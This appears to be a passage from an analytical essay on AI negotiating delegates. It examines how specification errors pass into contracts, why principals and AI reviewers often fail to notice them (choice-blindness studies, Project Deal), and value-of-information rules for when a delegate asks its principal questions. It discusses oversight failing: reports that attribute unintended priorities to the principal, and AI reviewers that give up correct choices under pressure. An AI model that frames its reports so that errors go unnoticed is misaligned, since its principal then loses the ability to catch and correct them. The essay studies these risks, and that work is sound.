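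*Mind or Message?*, by Li and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Nearly every pair of models in its negotiations reached an agreement, but almost no agreement was efficient. The test for efficiency was strict, since an agreement failed if even one of the 3,125 possible packages was better for one side and no worse for the other. On average, the agreements left 20.5% of the available joint value unclaimed. Packages picked at random from those both sides would accept would have left 24.1%, so the models did only slightly better than chance.

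Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, found that the difficulty lies in the interaction between models. They had models share a limited pool of resources between private projects, using only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information. Pairs of the same models often missed the solution. In 12.5% of rounds, both asked for the same quantity of a resource, and nearly half of those rounds ended with a result that could have been improved. The pairs also stuck to early plans, repeating the same division after 29.2% of rounds with a valid but improvable result.

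In one pairing, the researchers put both sides' full project details in the prompts. Equal splits that left value behind fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%, but how often models repeated a division that could have been improved rose from 23.1% to 46.7%. Better information can reduce such equal splits without making models good at finding trades.

Other results are more favourable. In a job-offer exercise, Zhu and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-5 models achieved 96.0% of the greatest possible joint gain, compared with 87.4% for pairs of trained business students. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 80.0%, but rose to 90.3% with added software that helped it track the other side's preferences and plan each round. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports weaker results for recent models. Across 160 buying and selling tasks, Claude came close to an efficient agreement in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4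 in 14.5%. Models can trade well in some settings, but their performance depends heavily on the task and the software around them.

### What better bargaining would change

None of these experiments gave a delegate a wrong specification, so any conclusion about specification errors is an inference. A delegate that stays near the opening offer or splits the difference will reach much the same contract whether its weights are right or wrong. If the shop's supplier opens with a contract that includes audits, a weak delegate may leave them in. A more skilled delegate would reach a contract that reflects its weights more exactly, including any errors in them.

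The blurring protects an owner whose specification is wrong, but it costs one whose specification is right. Let s be the delegate's skill at finding trades, from 0 for an even split to 1 for the full trade, and let p be the probability that it has the reversed weights instead of the correct ones. The owner's expected result is then:

0.5 + 0.2s × (1 − 2p)

More skill helps her on average if the specification is more likely to be right than reversed. But in the version of the contract where she needs some of each issue, a smaller chance of reversal is enough to make skill harmful on average. Full skill raises her result from 0.5 to 0.54 with the right weights and lowers it to 0.39 with the reversed ones, so she should prefer the less skilled delegate if the chance of reversed weights is above about 27%. The average may also be a poor guide when the loss involves something she would refuse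 whatever she got in return.

Skill at finding trades and skill at winning a larger share may not improve together. Liang and Xu found that the strongest models captured 98.9% of the available value and the weakest 91.0%, before counting losses from delay. Stronger models did not reliably win a larger share, though. When the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% of the gains as a seller. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did get somewhat more as a buyer. If this pattern carries over to contracts with several issues, better models will improve more reliably at finding trades than at winning larger shares. Finding more trades can hurt an owner whose specification is wrong, and she would need the larger shares to compensate her.

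Software that improves bargaining could have the same effect. The additions that Zhu and colleagues tested help a model infer what the other side wants and plan its own moves, but they don't check whether the model's account of its principal's values is correct.

### Do abler models also understand values better?

The main reason for optimism is that a more capable model might also be better at working out what its principal cares about. It could notice that a shop owner who asks about factory conditions in every email probably cares about more than price. In the formula above, p would fall as s rises, and skill would do less harm because the model would carry fewer errors into the negotiation.

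*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) argues that more capable AI predicts human intentions more accurately but can also do more harm when its objective is wrong, because it pursues that objective harder. In the paper's hypothetical example, a client reaches retirement and finds that her AI adviser has made her rich only on paper, when she wanted to be able to pay for things. The paper doesn't measure which effect is larger.

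Little evidence suggests that better models will solve the problem. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude described people's attitudes to risk better than GPT-5.4 did. This shows that models differ in this skill, but not that the skill improves with general ability. Imas and colleagues found that better models did little to reduce the effect of who wrote the prompt.

A delegate that can describe its principal's values won't necessarily protect them. Cosentino and colleagues gave some models a summary of the other side's priorities. The models usually identified those priorities correctly in their reasoning, but sellers given the summary did worse than sellers without it. This finding concerns an opponent's preferences, and a model may make better use of its own principal's.

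How much a delegate has to learn depends on the contract. Marklund and colleagues argue that making a fixed objective safe for an extremely capable machine would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. But in the basic shop contract, the delegate only needs to know whether the owner's audit weight is above or below 0.5, so a modest improvement in understanding could prevent the whole loss, even if it would do little for a system with far wider powers.

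But the delegate can only infer what the evidence supports. Instructions that put price first are plausible for a shop, so without other evidence even a brilliant model has no reason to doubt them. If it also has her emails turning away uninspected suppliers, it can detect a conflict, but it still has to decide whether to trust its reading of those emails over her instructions. If it overrides her instructions on a mistaken guess, it introduces an error that she didn't make.

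## Would the principal notice?

If the delegate carries an error into the contract, the shop owner may still catch it when she sees the result. She first sees the delegate's report, which in the basic shop contract gives a score of 0.7, the same score a correctly instructed delegate would have reported. The contract does score 0.7 by the delegate's specification, so the delegate isn't deceiving her.

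### Why the delegate's score can't reveal the error

The delegate calculates its score from the contract's terms and the specification, not from what the owner values, so neither the score nor a recalculation of it can reveal a wrong weight in the specification. A second AI system that reviews the contract against the same specification can't detect the error either.

A score can even keep rising while nothing improves, as Wu found in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). The experiment concerned the quality of AI-written text, not negotiation. AI developers often train a program on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that it scores the kind they prefer more highly. Wu reversed a random half of these choices before training, so the data no longer showed which responses people preferred. The program then picked the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The more responses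 it had to choose from, the higher it scored its picks, but a program trained on the unaltered choices rated those picks no better than random ones. Much of this rise is arithmetic, because the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of two, whatever the scores measure. Similarly, a delegate that approaches more suppliers will tend to report better deals, even if its weights are wrong.

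The supplier has no reason to object to an error that is harmless or even beneficial to it. If the supplier grants a large discount without much resistance, the owner might take that as a warning, since the supplier may be glad to be rid of something. But good trades also go through easily, because each side gives up what it values less.

The principal may not be able to detect the error from the goods either. If the delegate got a colour wrong, she will find out when the first box arrives, but shirts from an uninspected workshop look like any others.

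### What people noticed in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence on whether people can tell how well a delegate has served them, though it concerns the prices of household goods rather than ethical priorities. For one week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office had Claude models buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 per person. Claude first interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their delegate to bargain. The answers became the delegate's instructions. The delegates then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack. Once trading began, they had no contact with their principals, not even to confirm a deal.

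Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel. In the real one, whose deals the participants later carried out, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. These delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Another market also used only Opus. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

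People with Haiku got worse deals. In the mixed markets, they each completed about two fewer deals than people with Opus. Among items that sold more than once across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more per item. One person sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Anthropic notes that the estimates for buyers and sellers may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities to trade.

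The participants hardly seemed to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. They also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets, without knowing how the markets differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a split not significantly different from chance.

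With so few people, the test could easily have missed a real ability to tell the two apart. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to favour Opus for the result to be significant by the usual standard. The 11 who favoured Haiku weren't necessarily mistaken, because the two results contained different items, and a person can reasonably prefer getting a book she wanted to earning five dollars more. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, because they didn't reflect a gap that was clear once Anthropic compared prices for the same items across markets. An ordinary user has only one market and can't make that comparison.

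One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, so the mistake was easy to spot. His delegate had inferred his taste remarkably well from a short interview, but its specification lacked the information that he didn't need another board. This is the closest thing in Project Deal to a specification error with a known result.

Some participants asked for a friendly delegate, while others told theirs to start with lowball offers. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave such instructions did get about $6 more per item, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. The delegates could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy and got one. Anthropic acknowledges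 some tension with the car experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which the wording of the prompts had a large effect on results. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a number the principal states will affect the price even if it is wrong, while a request to bargain hard may not. A principal who asked for hard bargaining and got a decent price could easily credit her instruction even if it made no difference.

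Project Deal varied the strength of the model but gave nobody a delegate with deliberately wrong instructions, so the results can't show how often people would notice one. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that makes the models, and were probably more inclined than most people to trust them. A loss of a few dollars is also easy to miss, whereas the shop owner might well notice that a contract contains no audits at all, if she reads enough of it.

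### Defending an answer one never gave

Even if she reads the clause, she may not object to it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to combat crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read three answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two of the three statements. The person's unchanged ratings for those two now expressed the opposite view.

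Participants detected 47% of these reversals, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. But 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. An undetected reversal moved a person's position by 4.4 points on average, so many had expressed fairly strong views. Participants were more likely to catch a reversal of a more extreme answer, but they still missed 31% of reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than others.

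Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and later experiments have found very different amounts of it. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), people answering political questions during a Swedish election campaign detected at most 22% of the changes to their answers. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the experiment for Argentina's 2015 presidential election, and participants detected 40% of the changes in person and 45% online. In *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020), researchers secretly moved New Yorkers' ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump towards the middle of the scale. Participants corrected only 12% of the changes they discussed, and 94% justified the more neutral overall score as their own.

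Wu tried a similar swap with 50 people who chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. When the page showed a rejected response as their choice, they failed to report 91% of the swaps. They couldn't see the two responses side by side at that point, just as a person who approves a finished contract usually can't see what other terms were possible.

The main criticism of this research is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs, then sometimes showed them the rejected photograph as if they had chosen it. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but identified 84% when the researchers later explained the trick and asked which choices had been swapped. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned,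 which suggests surprise. Many of those who kept quiet had assumed that they pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with photographs of faces, where 23 participants objected to 60% of the swaps at the time but identified only 43% afterwards.

It is unclear how far this criticism applies to moral opinions. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they let them stand, which fits the idea that they half noticed. But when Hall and colleagues explained the trick afterwards and asked whether people had suspected anything, few further reversals came to light. Grassi and colleagues suggest that a good magic trick can persuade people they have misremembered their answer. In any case, as Wu points out about AI training data, a person who notices and says nothing leaves the same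 record as one who never noticed.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose the shop owner's delegate presents the finished contract with the note, "As you asked, I put price first." She didn't mean to ask for that, but the note attributes the priority to her, much as the altered survey attributed opinions to people in the park. She might protest, or she might remember how thin last year's margins were, decide that putting price first was sensible, and approve the contract.

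She has some advantages over the people in these experiments. Nobody is using sleight of hand on her, she has money and a conviction at stake, and she can take the contract away and read it. Firm commitments may also be harder to change than single answers. None of the 56 people whom Rieznik and colleagues interviewed in person changed how they planned to vote, even after seeing a false summary that placed them on the other side. The owner's refusal to buy from anyone who employs children may be just as firm. But the people in the park had stated their opinions only minutes earlier, while she may have written her instructions months ago, or never stated a view on audits at all. If she never stated one, she has no earlier answer to check the note against.

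If the principal is happy with the contract later, that is weak evidence that it was right, since she may like it partly because she approved it. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a meta-analysis of choice experiments by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, provides evidence for this effect.

A mistaken approval can also make the next contract worse. If the delegate learns from what she approves, it will treat the approval as evidence that she really does put price first. People probably make such mistakes most often in close cases, where they are least sure, and mistakes in those cases may also harm the delegate's learning the most. In Wu's experiments, swapping 30% of the choices nearly destroyed the scoring program's ability to tell good responses from bad ones when the swaps were in the closest cases, but did much less damage when they were in the clearest ones.

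Using another AI system as the reviewer doesn't solve the problem, even if it has its own account of her values. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead said that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave up its choice in about 91% of cases. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give in less often.

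### Making an error visible

A review can expose a specification error only if it draws on something other than the specification. It should also make objecting easy. Many of Grassi and colleagues' participants could point out a swap when asked, so asking the owner "Which of these terms would you not have chosen?" will probably reveal more objections than an "Approve" button.

The delegate's report to the owner could begin with what the delegate gave up. The owner can judge a trade like "no inspections this year, in return for the full discount", but not a score of 0.7. Research on consumer choice suggests that people often overlook what they are giving up unless something reminds them, although some studies have found no such effect. But a delegate whose specification leaves out audits won't count their loss as a concession, so it won't list it. A clause-by-clause comparison with last year's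 contract avoids this problem because it doesn't use the delegate's weights. If there are too many changes to read, sorting them by those weights would put the audits at the bottom. It may be better to begin with the changes the supplier pushed for hardest, since those probably save it the most.

The delegate could also show the owner several contracts that the supplier would accept, and have her rank them before it reveals which one it favours. In the basic shop contract, these could be full audits with no discount, a full discount with no audits, and half of each. The supplier gets 0.5 from each. The owner would rank full audits first and the full discount last, while the delegate's weights produce the reverse order.

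Because the test uses contracts that the supplier values equally, it is sensitive to errors that would make the delegate sign the wrong contract. In this example, the delegate's ranking reverses at an audit weight of 0.5, and below that weight it signs the wrong contract. A delegate that uses 0.6 therefore passes the test, as it should, while one that uses 0.49 fails. A single matching ranking is not conclusive, because a random ordering of three contracts would match the delegate's one time in six.

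The contracts should carry no label such as "recommended" or "based on your priorities", because people in the choice-blindness experiments defended answers that researchers told them were their own. People may still miss the difference without labels, since the unlabelled rankings in Project Deal did not reliably favour the stronger model. But the results people ranked there differed in many items at once, and the price gaps were small. Three contracts that differ only in audits and discount should be easier to tell apart, though Anthropic didn't test such a comparison.

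Somebody also has to make sure the contracts differ on the right issues, because a delegate that knows nothing about audits might offer three contracts that all lack them. The owner needs a way to reject a contract outright, because ranking it last doesn't mean she would refuse it. Since Landy and colleagues found that moral judgments can reverse when people compare cases side by side, a mismatch shows only that her ranking and the specification conflict. Asking for her reasons would help to settle which is right.

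The owner's choices provide another check on the specification. They are a better check than her opinion of it, because Ellis and Huang found that people misjudge which description of them works better. Before the talks, she could choose one contract from each of ten invented pairs, with each pair setting some share of the audits against an equal share of the largest discount. The designer would keep these choices out of the delegate's instructions and count how many the specification reproduces. Suppose she picks the audits nine times and the discount once by mistake, which would make her about as consistent as people were in the kidney study. The correct weights would match nine of her choices. The reversed weights would match only one, and so would a specification that left out audits. Ten choices can therefore reveal a large error, though they wouldn't show whether a weight should be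 0.6 or 0.7.

Wu's results give some support to keeping a separate set of choices. Statistical tests reliably detected a scoring program trained on records with 20% of the choices swapped, but they needed either several trained programs or a reference known to be clean. The owner's separate choices would serve as that reference, although they would not be perfectly clean. She spends no money when she chooses between invented contracts, so she may favour audits more than she would if she were paying for them. The pairs also cover only the issues the designer thought to include. If the designer didn't think of subcontracting, none of the ten pairs will cover it, and the owner is more likely to discover the omission by comparing the new contract with last year's.

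## When is a question to the principal worth its cost?

A delegate can also ask the owner questions during the talks, to catch errors before there is a finished contract to review. But each question takes some of her time, and if the delegate asks about everything, she might as well negotiate for herself. Decision theorists worked out how to make this trade-off in the 1960s. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning an answer before acting, and a delegate should ask if that improvement is worth more to the owner than the time she would spend answering. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from simulations with assigned values, not from people with ethical priorities.

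In the basic shop contract, the delegate's instructions weight the discount at 0.7 and audits at 0.3. Suppose the delegate sees a 20% chance that these weights are swapped. If it acts at once, it signs for the full discount, which is worth 0.7 to the owner if the instructions are right and 0.3 if the weights are swapped. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If it asks first and she answers correctly, it signs the right contract either way, which is worth 0.70 to her. The question is therefore worth 0.08, and the delegate should ask if asking costs less than that.

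A cost of 0.08 would be very high for one question. If a full discount of 20% is worth 0.3 to the owner, 0.08 is equivalent to 5.3% off the price, or about $2,700 on a $50,000 yearly contract. Two minutes of her time is worth far less. The cost of asking matters more when the contract is small, when there are hundreds of possible questions, or when the supplier might withdraw its offer before she replies.

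The value of the question also depends on how unsure the delegate is. It is 0.4 times the chance that the weights are swapped, up to a maximum of 0.2 when that chance is 50%. Above 50%, the delegate would act on the swapped weights without asking, so the value falls.

These figures apply only if the owner's answer is always right, but people in the kidney study sometimes gave an answer that differed from their usual one. If the owner answers wrongly one time in ten and the delegate allows for this, the question is worth only 0.04. If she answers wrongly one time in five, the question is worth nothing, because her answer is no more reliable than the instructions the delegate already has.

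### Answers that change nothing

A question is also useless if no answer would change the delegate's next offer. Suppose the delegate knows that the owner cares more about audits than the discount, but not whether the weight on audits is 0.6 or 0.7. It would propose full audits and no discount either way, so asking would waste her time. A delegate that asked questions just to reduce its uncertainty might ask anyway.

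Baarslag and Kaisers give an example in which the same question can be useful or useless. A homeowner's energy system can offer a neighbour some battery capacity now or some energy in 15 minutes. The immediate deal's value to her is known, but the later one could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The system can ask her whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75. A "yes" would raise that deal's expected value to 0.875, and a "no" would lower it to 0.625.

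If the immediate deal is worth 0.6, the system should offer the later one first whatever the homeowner says, so the question has no value. If the immediate deal is worth 0.7, the system would offer it first if the homeowner said "no". The question is then worth 0.024 if the neighbour has an 80% chance of accepting each deal. The value is small partly because the answer affects only the order of the offers, and the system can still propose the second deal if the neighbour refuses the first.

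Mohammad and Nakadai (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*. It covers a delegate that plans its offers in descending order of expected value to the principal. Asking her whether an agreement is worth more than some amount has a value of exactly zero if neither answer would change the agreement's place in that order.

That zero applies only to the current negotiation. The difference between audit weights of 0.6 and 0.7 could matter with next year's supplier, whose costs may be different. A delegate that expects to work for the same owner for years therefore has reason to ask some questions that wouldn't be worth asking for one contract alone.

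### The index rule

A delegate that could ask its principal about a dozen possible agreements has to choose which to ask about first, and each answer affects whether it should ask again. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) solves a version of this problem. In its model, the delegate can ask the principal how much a complete agreement is worth to her, and her answer settles that agreement's value. The delegate may propose or accept only agreements it has asked about, because it might otherwise sign one that is worth less to her than no deal.

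Baarslag and Gerding noticed that this is the same as a problem about closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown prize and costs something to open. The economist Martin Weitzman had solved it in 1979 and named it after Pandora. In the negotiation version, each possible agreement has an index, z, which solves this equation:

cost of asking = E[max(value − z, 0)]

E is the average over the values the delegate thinks are possible. The right-hand side is the delegate's expected gain from asking about this agreement when it already has one worth z. The index is therefore how good a known agreement must be before asking about this one stops being worthwhile.

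Suppose an agreement is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and asking the principal about it costs 0.02. The agreement's index is then 0.8. If the delegate already has an agreement worth 0.8, there is a 20% chance that the new one is better, and if so, it is better by 0.1 on average. The expected gain from asking is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which equals the cost.

The delegate asks about the agreement with the highest index first, then the next highest, and stops as soon as the best value it knows of exceeds every remaining index. If the other side might refuse an agreement, the delegate replaces that agreement's value with an average of the value and what it expects to get after a refusal, weighted by the chances of acceptance and refusal.

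Baarslag and Gerding illustrate the rule with a delegate buying software. Going without the software is worth 0.2 to the buyer, each question lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.2, and the talks are nearly over.

| Proposal | Worth to the buyer | Chance the supplier accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 to 1 | certain | 0.37 |
| Attractive | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |
| Safe | 0.4 to 0.6 | certain | 0.3 |

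The risky proposal and the safe one have the same average value, but the delegate asks about the risky one first because a good answer would be enough to decide. If the buyer values the risky proposal at more than 0.325, the delegate accepts it. Otherwise, the delegate asks about the attractive proposal and sends that proposal regardless of the answer, since even a 50% chance of 0.8 is better than the alternatives. The delegate never asks about the safe proposal.

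They compared the index rule with other strategies in 200 invented scenarios, each with ten possible agreements and a no-deal value of 0.25. The others asked about a random agreement in each round, about all ten, or about those with the highest expected value after subtracting the cost of asking. The index rule did significantly better than all of them when a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. When questions were free, it matched the strategy of asking about all ten, but that strategy quickly began to do very badly as the cost rose. Once a question cost more than about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and break off the talks.

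In these simulations, Baarslag and Gerding drew each agreement's true value at random from the range of values the delegate considered possible, using the delegate's own probabilities. This favored the delegate, which was often uncertain but never overconfident.

### Questions that need only a rough answer

Baarslag and Kaisers let the delegate ask rough questions, such as whether an agreement is worth more than 0.7, because few people can say that a contract is worth exactly 0.43 to them. They also let it propose agreements whose value is still uncertain. The delegate can make only a fixed number of offers before a deadline. It works out the best sequence of offers given its current beliefs, and the best sequence after each possible answer to each question. It then asks the question with the largest expected gain after costs, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. When no question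 has an expected gain greater than its cost, the delegate stops asking and starts bargaining.

This stopping rule considers only the next question, because evaluating every possible series of questions and answers would take far too long. It can therefore miss a pair of questions that would be worth asking together but not separately.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule in three scenarios from the field's yearly contest, including a laptop purchase and a flight booking, with ten offers allowed in each. A delegate using the rule beat delegates that chose questions to reduce their uncertainty as much as possible, whatever the cost of asking. It did significantly better than a delegate that asked nothing, as long as a question cost less than 6% of the highest attainable value. Above that, a delegate did best by relying on what it already knew.

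The questions in Baarslag and Kaisers's experiments came from a fixed list. Mohammad and Nakadai instead let the delegate choose any amount and ask whether an agreement was worth more than that, and they showed how to calculate the most useful amount to ask about. In ten scenarios with between 11 and 1,001 possible agreements, their method won higher values on average than both the index rule and an earlier method that used a fixed list. The gain over the earlier method was small, and significant only when a question cost less than 0.035. The calculation was also more than a thousand times slower than the index rule. Their model assumes that the other side never walks away, but a supplier may not wait for the owner to answer.

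A shop owner still can't easily answer "Is this contract worth more than 0.7?" Mohammad and Nakadai point out that this is equivalent to asking whether she would rather have the contract for certain or take a gamble with a 70% chance of the best possible contract and a 30% chance of the worst. Asking it that way may work for software or flights. But if the worst contract relies on forced labour, an owner who refuses any gamble that might lead to it will always choose the certain contract. The delegate would then conclude that every contract except the worst is worth nearly 1, including ones she dislikes.

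The principal may find it easier to say which of two contracts she prefers. Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag (2019) designed a delegate that asks only such questions in *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*. The delegate assumes that similar options have similar values, so each answer also helps it estimate the values of other options. They tested it on ten options, which a simulated principal scored from 1 to 10. When each question reduced the final result by 3%, the delegate asked 1.8 questions on average and achieved a result of 6.5, while a delegate that chose its questions at random asked 4.4 and achieved 4.0.

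Other researchers have studied how much a delegate can learn from such limited answers. In *Automated Negotiations Under User Preference Uncertainty*, Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues (2019) found that a delegate trading energy could build an accurate model of its user from a small number of comparisons. In *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation*, Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2024) looked for the series of questions that would most reduce a delegate's uncertainty about its user's preferences in a negotiation over several issues. By their measure, it would be worth learning whether the audit weight is 0.6 or 0.7 even where the difference doesn't affect the shop contract.

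### Language models that calculate whether to ask

The older methods need a list of possible agreements and a probability for each value. Two groups have recently had language models supply these inputs, though for tasks other than negotiation. The model proposes several things the user might want, estimates how likely each one is, and simulates the user's answers to a question. It then calculates whether the question is worth asking.

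Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each task. These included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model reported enough confidence. Because the calculation includes the stakes, a model could ask more questions about a disease than about an animal in a guessing game, even when each question cost the same.

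The two failures came when the cost per question was high. In a test that mixed animals and diseases, the method scored 5.01 at a cost of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a cost of 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. The model had apparently overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

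Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a similar method on a simulated household assistant that had to cook for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

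In another of their tests, on ambiguous questions, the simulated user could sometimes correct the assistant's answer. The assistant then asked fewer clarifying questions and relied on corrections, because it could also learn from them what the user wanted. The shop owner can correct a draft contract but not a signed one, so a delegate that shows her a draft may not need to ask as much beforehand.

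Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models, which decide for themselves whether to ask. These models asked for clarification less often when the researchers set them to reason for longer. They apparently used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they had understood the question. If delegates behave the same way, an owner who pays for longer reasoning about her contract may get fewer questions about what she wants from it.

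### Why confident errors go unasked

All these methods rely on the delegate's beliefs about the principal, and Baarslag and Kaisers say that theirs is optimal only with respect to those beliefs. Suppose the shop delegate thinks there is only a 1% chance that the weights are swapped, and a question costs 0.01. The question seems worth 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, so the delegate doesn't ask. If the weights are in fact swapped, the owner loses 0.4.

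If the delegate's 1% estimate is accurate, it is right not to ask, because asking 100 such owners would cost 1.0 in total and save one of them 0.4. But if more than 2.5% of these delegates have the weights swapped, asking all the owners would save more than it cost. So whether the rule serves principals well depends on how often delegates are wrong when they are nearly certain.

The only errors this rule lets into signed contracts are those the delegate thought unlikely. Suppose a delegate handles 1,000 contracts for different owners. For 200 of them, it correctly estimates a 20% chance that the weights are swapped. For the other 800, it estimates 1% when the true figure is 5%. It asks the 200 owners and corrects 40 errors. It doesn't ask the other 800, and it signs 40 bad contracts that cost their owners 16 in total. Asking all 800 would have cost 8.

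A delegate can easily become confident about the wrong priority when the instructions look plausible, as the shop owner's do. If the specification leaves out audits, the delegate may assign zero probability to their being important, and would then see no value in asking about them. Language models can have this problem even when they consider several possibilities. For the ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the model consider five guesses at what the user meant. If none of a delegate's five guesses about the owner included audits, it would have no reason to ask about them.

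Confidence can also lead the delegate to give the owner's answer little weight. Suppose it puts the chance that the weights are swapped at 1% and assumes that she answers wrongly one time in ten. If she tells it that audits come first, it will raise the chance to about 8% and still sign for the full discount. Since her answer wouldn't change what it does, the delegate gains nothing by asking, even if asking takes no time or effort. If it treats each answer as independent, she would have to correct it three times before it changed its offer. A delegate that considers only the value of the next question would therefore never ask the first one.

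Baarslag and Gerding require the delegate to ask about an agreement before signing it, which gives some protection. Suppose the supplier would accept a full discount, full audits or half of each, and a question costs 0.02. A delegate that is certain of the reversed weights expects the full discount to be worth 0.7, half of each 0.5 and full audits 0.3. It has to ask about the full discount before signing, and the owner says it is worth 0.3. The delegate then asks about half of each, learns it is worth 0.5, and stops because it is still certain that full audits are worth only 0.3.

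With the cost of two questions deducted, the owner gets 0.46 instead of 0.3. The delegate never asks about the contract that is worth 0.7 to her, because the model treats the value of each agreement as independent of the others. A delegate that used one answer to learn about similar options, like the one Leahu and colleagues designed, might realise it was wrong about audits in general. Baarslag and Kaisers's model doesn't require the delegate to ask before signing, so one that was certain of the reversed weights would sign for the full discount without asking anything.

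The simulations can't show how common confident errors are, because their delegates either had accurate beliefs or began with none. Baarslag and Kaisers's delegate, for example, initially treated every value as equally likely for every agreement. The Ask2Decide benchmark, described in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), offers a better way to look for confident errors. It hides facts that a model could ask a person about, and a solver calculates how much worse the model's decision can be without each fact. This measures what a question is worth independently of the model's own estimate. A similar test for negotiation would need a principal whose ethical priorities the researchers already knew.

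### Making a confident delegate ask

A designer can keep the delegate from becoming too sure of itself by never letting its estimated chance of swapped weights fall below 5%. The question is then always worth at least 0.02, so the delegate will ask it at a cost of 0.01. But the delegate then doubts everything equally. Suppose it could be wrong about 20 matters, each with a true error rate of 1% and a possible loss of 0.4. It will ask 20 questions, at a total cost of 0.20, to avoid an expected loss of 0.08.

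The 5% minimum also works only if the delegate trusts the owner's answers. If the delegate assumes that the owner is wrong one time in ten, the minimum must be above 10% for the question to have any value. The minimum can't help with an issue that nobody included in the specification, because the delegate has no belief about that issue to make less certain.

Another remedy is to ask some questions at random, regardless of the calculation's result. If the delegate had asked one in twenty of the 800 owners it was sure about, it would have asked 40 questions at a cost of 0.4, and would probably have found about two errors, saving 0.8. Finding two errors in 40 would also suggest that the delegate's true error rate is higher than 1%, although a delegate whose rate really was 1% would find at least two about 6% of the time. A firm that negotiates with thousands of suppliers could use such results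 to correct its delegate's confidence. If the same wrong weight affects every contract, a delegate that has a one in twenty chance of asking about each contract has a 64% chance of checking that weight at least once in the first 20.

Random questions do little for an owner who signs one contract a year, because her contract has only a 5% chance of being checked. In simulations by Leahu and colleagues and by Mohammad and Nakadai, delegates that asked at random also got worse results than those that calculated what to ask. The simulated delegates weren't overconfident to begin with, so these results are evidence against using random questions to learn preferences, but not against using them to find confident errors.

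If the owner can name an ethical priority, it is better to make the question compulsory. The delegate might have to ask her before signing any contract with an uninspected workshop, however sure it is that she wouldn't mind. In the example with 1,000 contracts, asking all 800 remaining owners would cost 8 and save 16. If the delegate's 1% estimate had been accurate, the same questions would have saved only 3.2, a net loss of 4.8 for protection the owners mostly didn't need.

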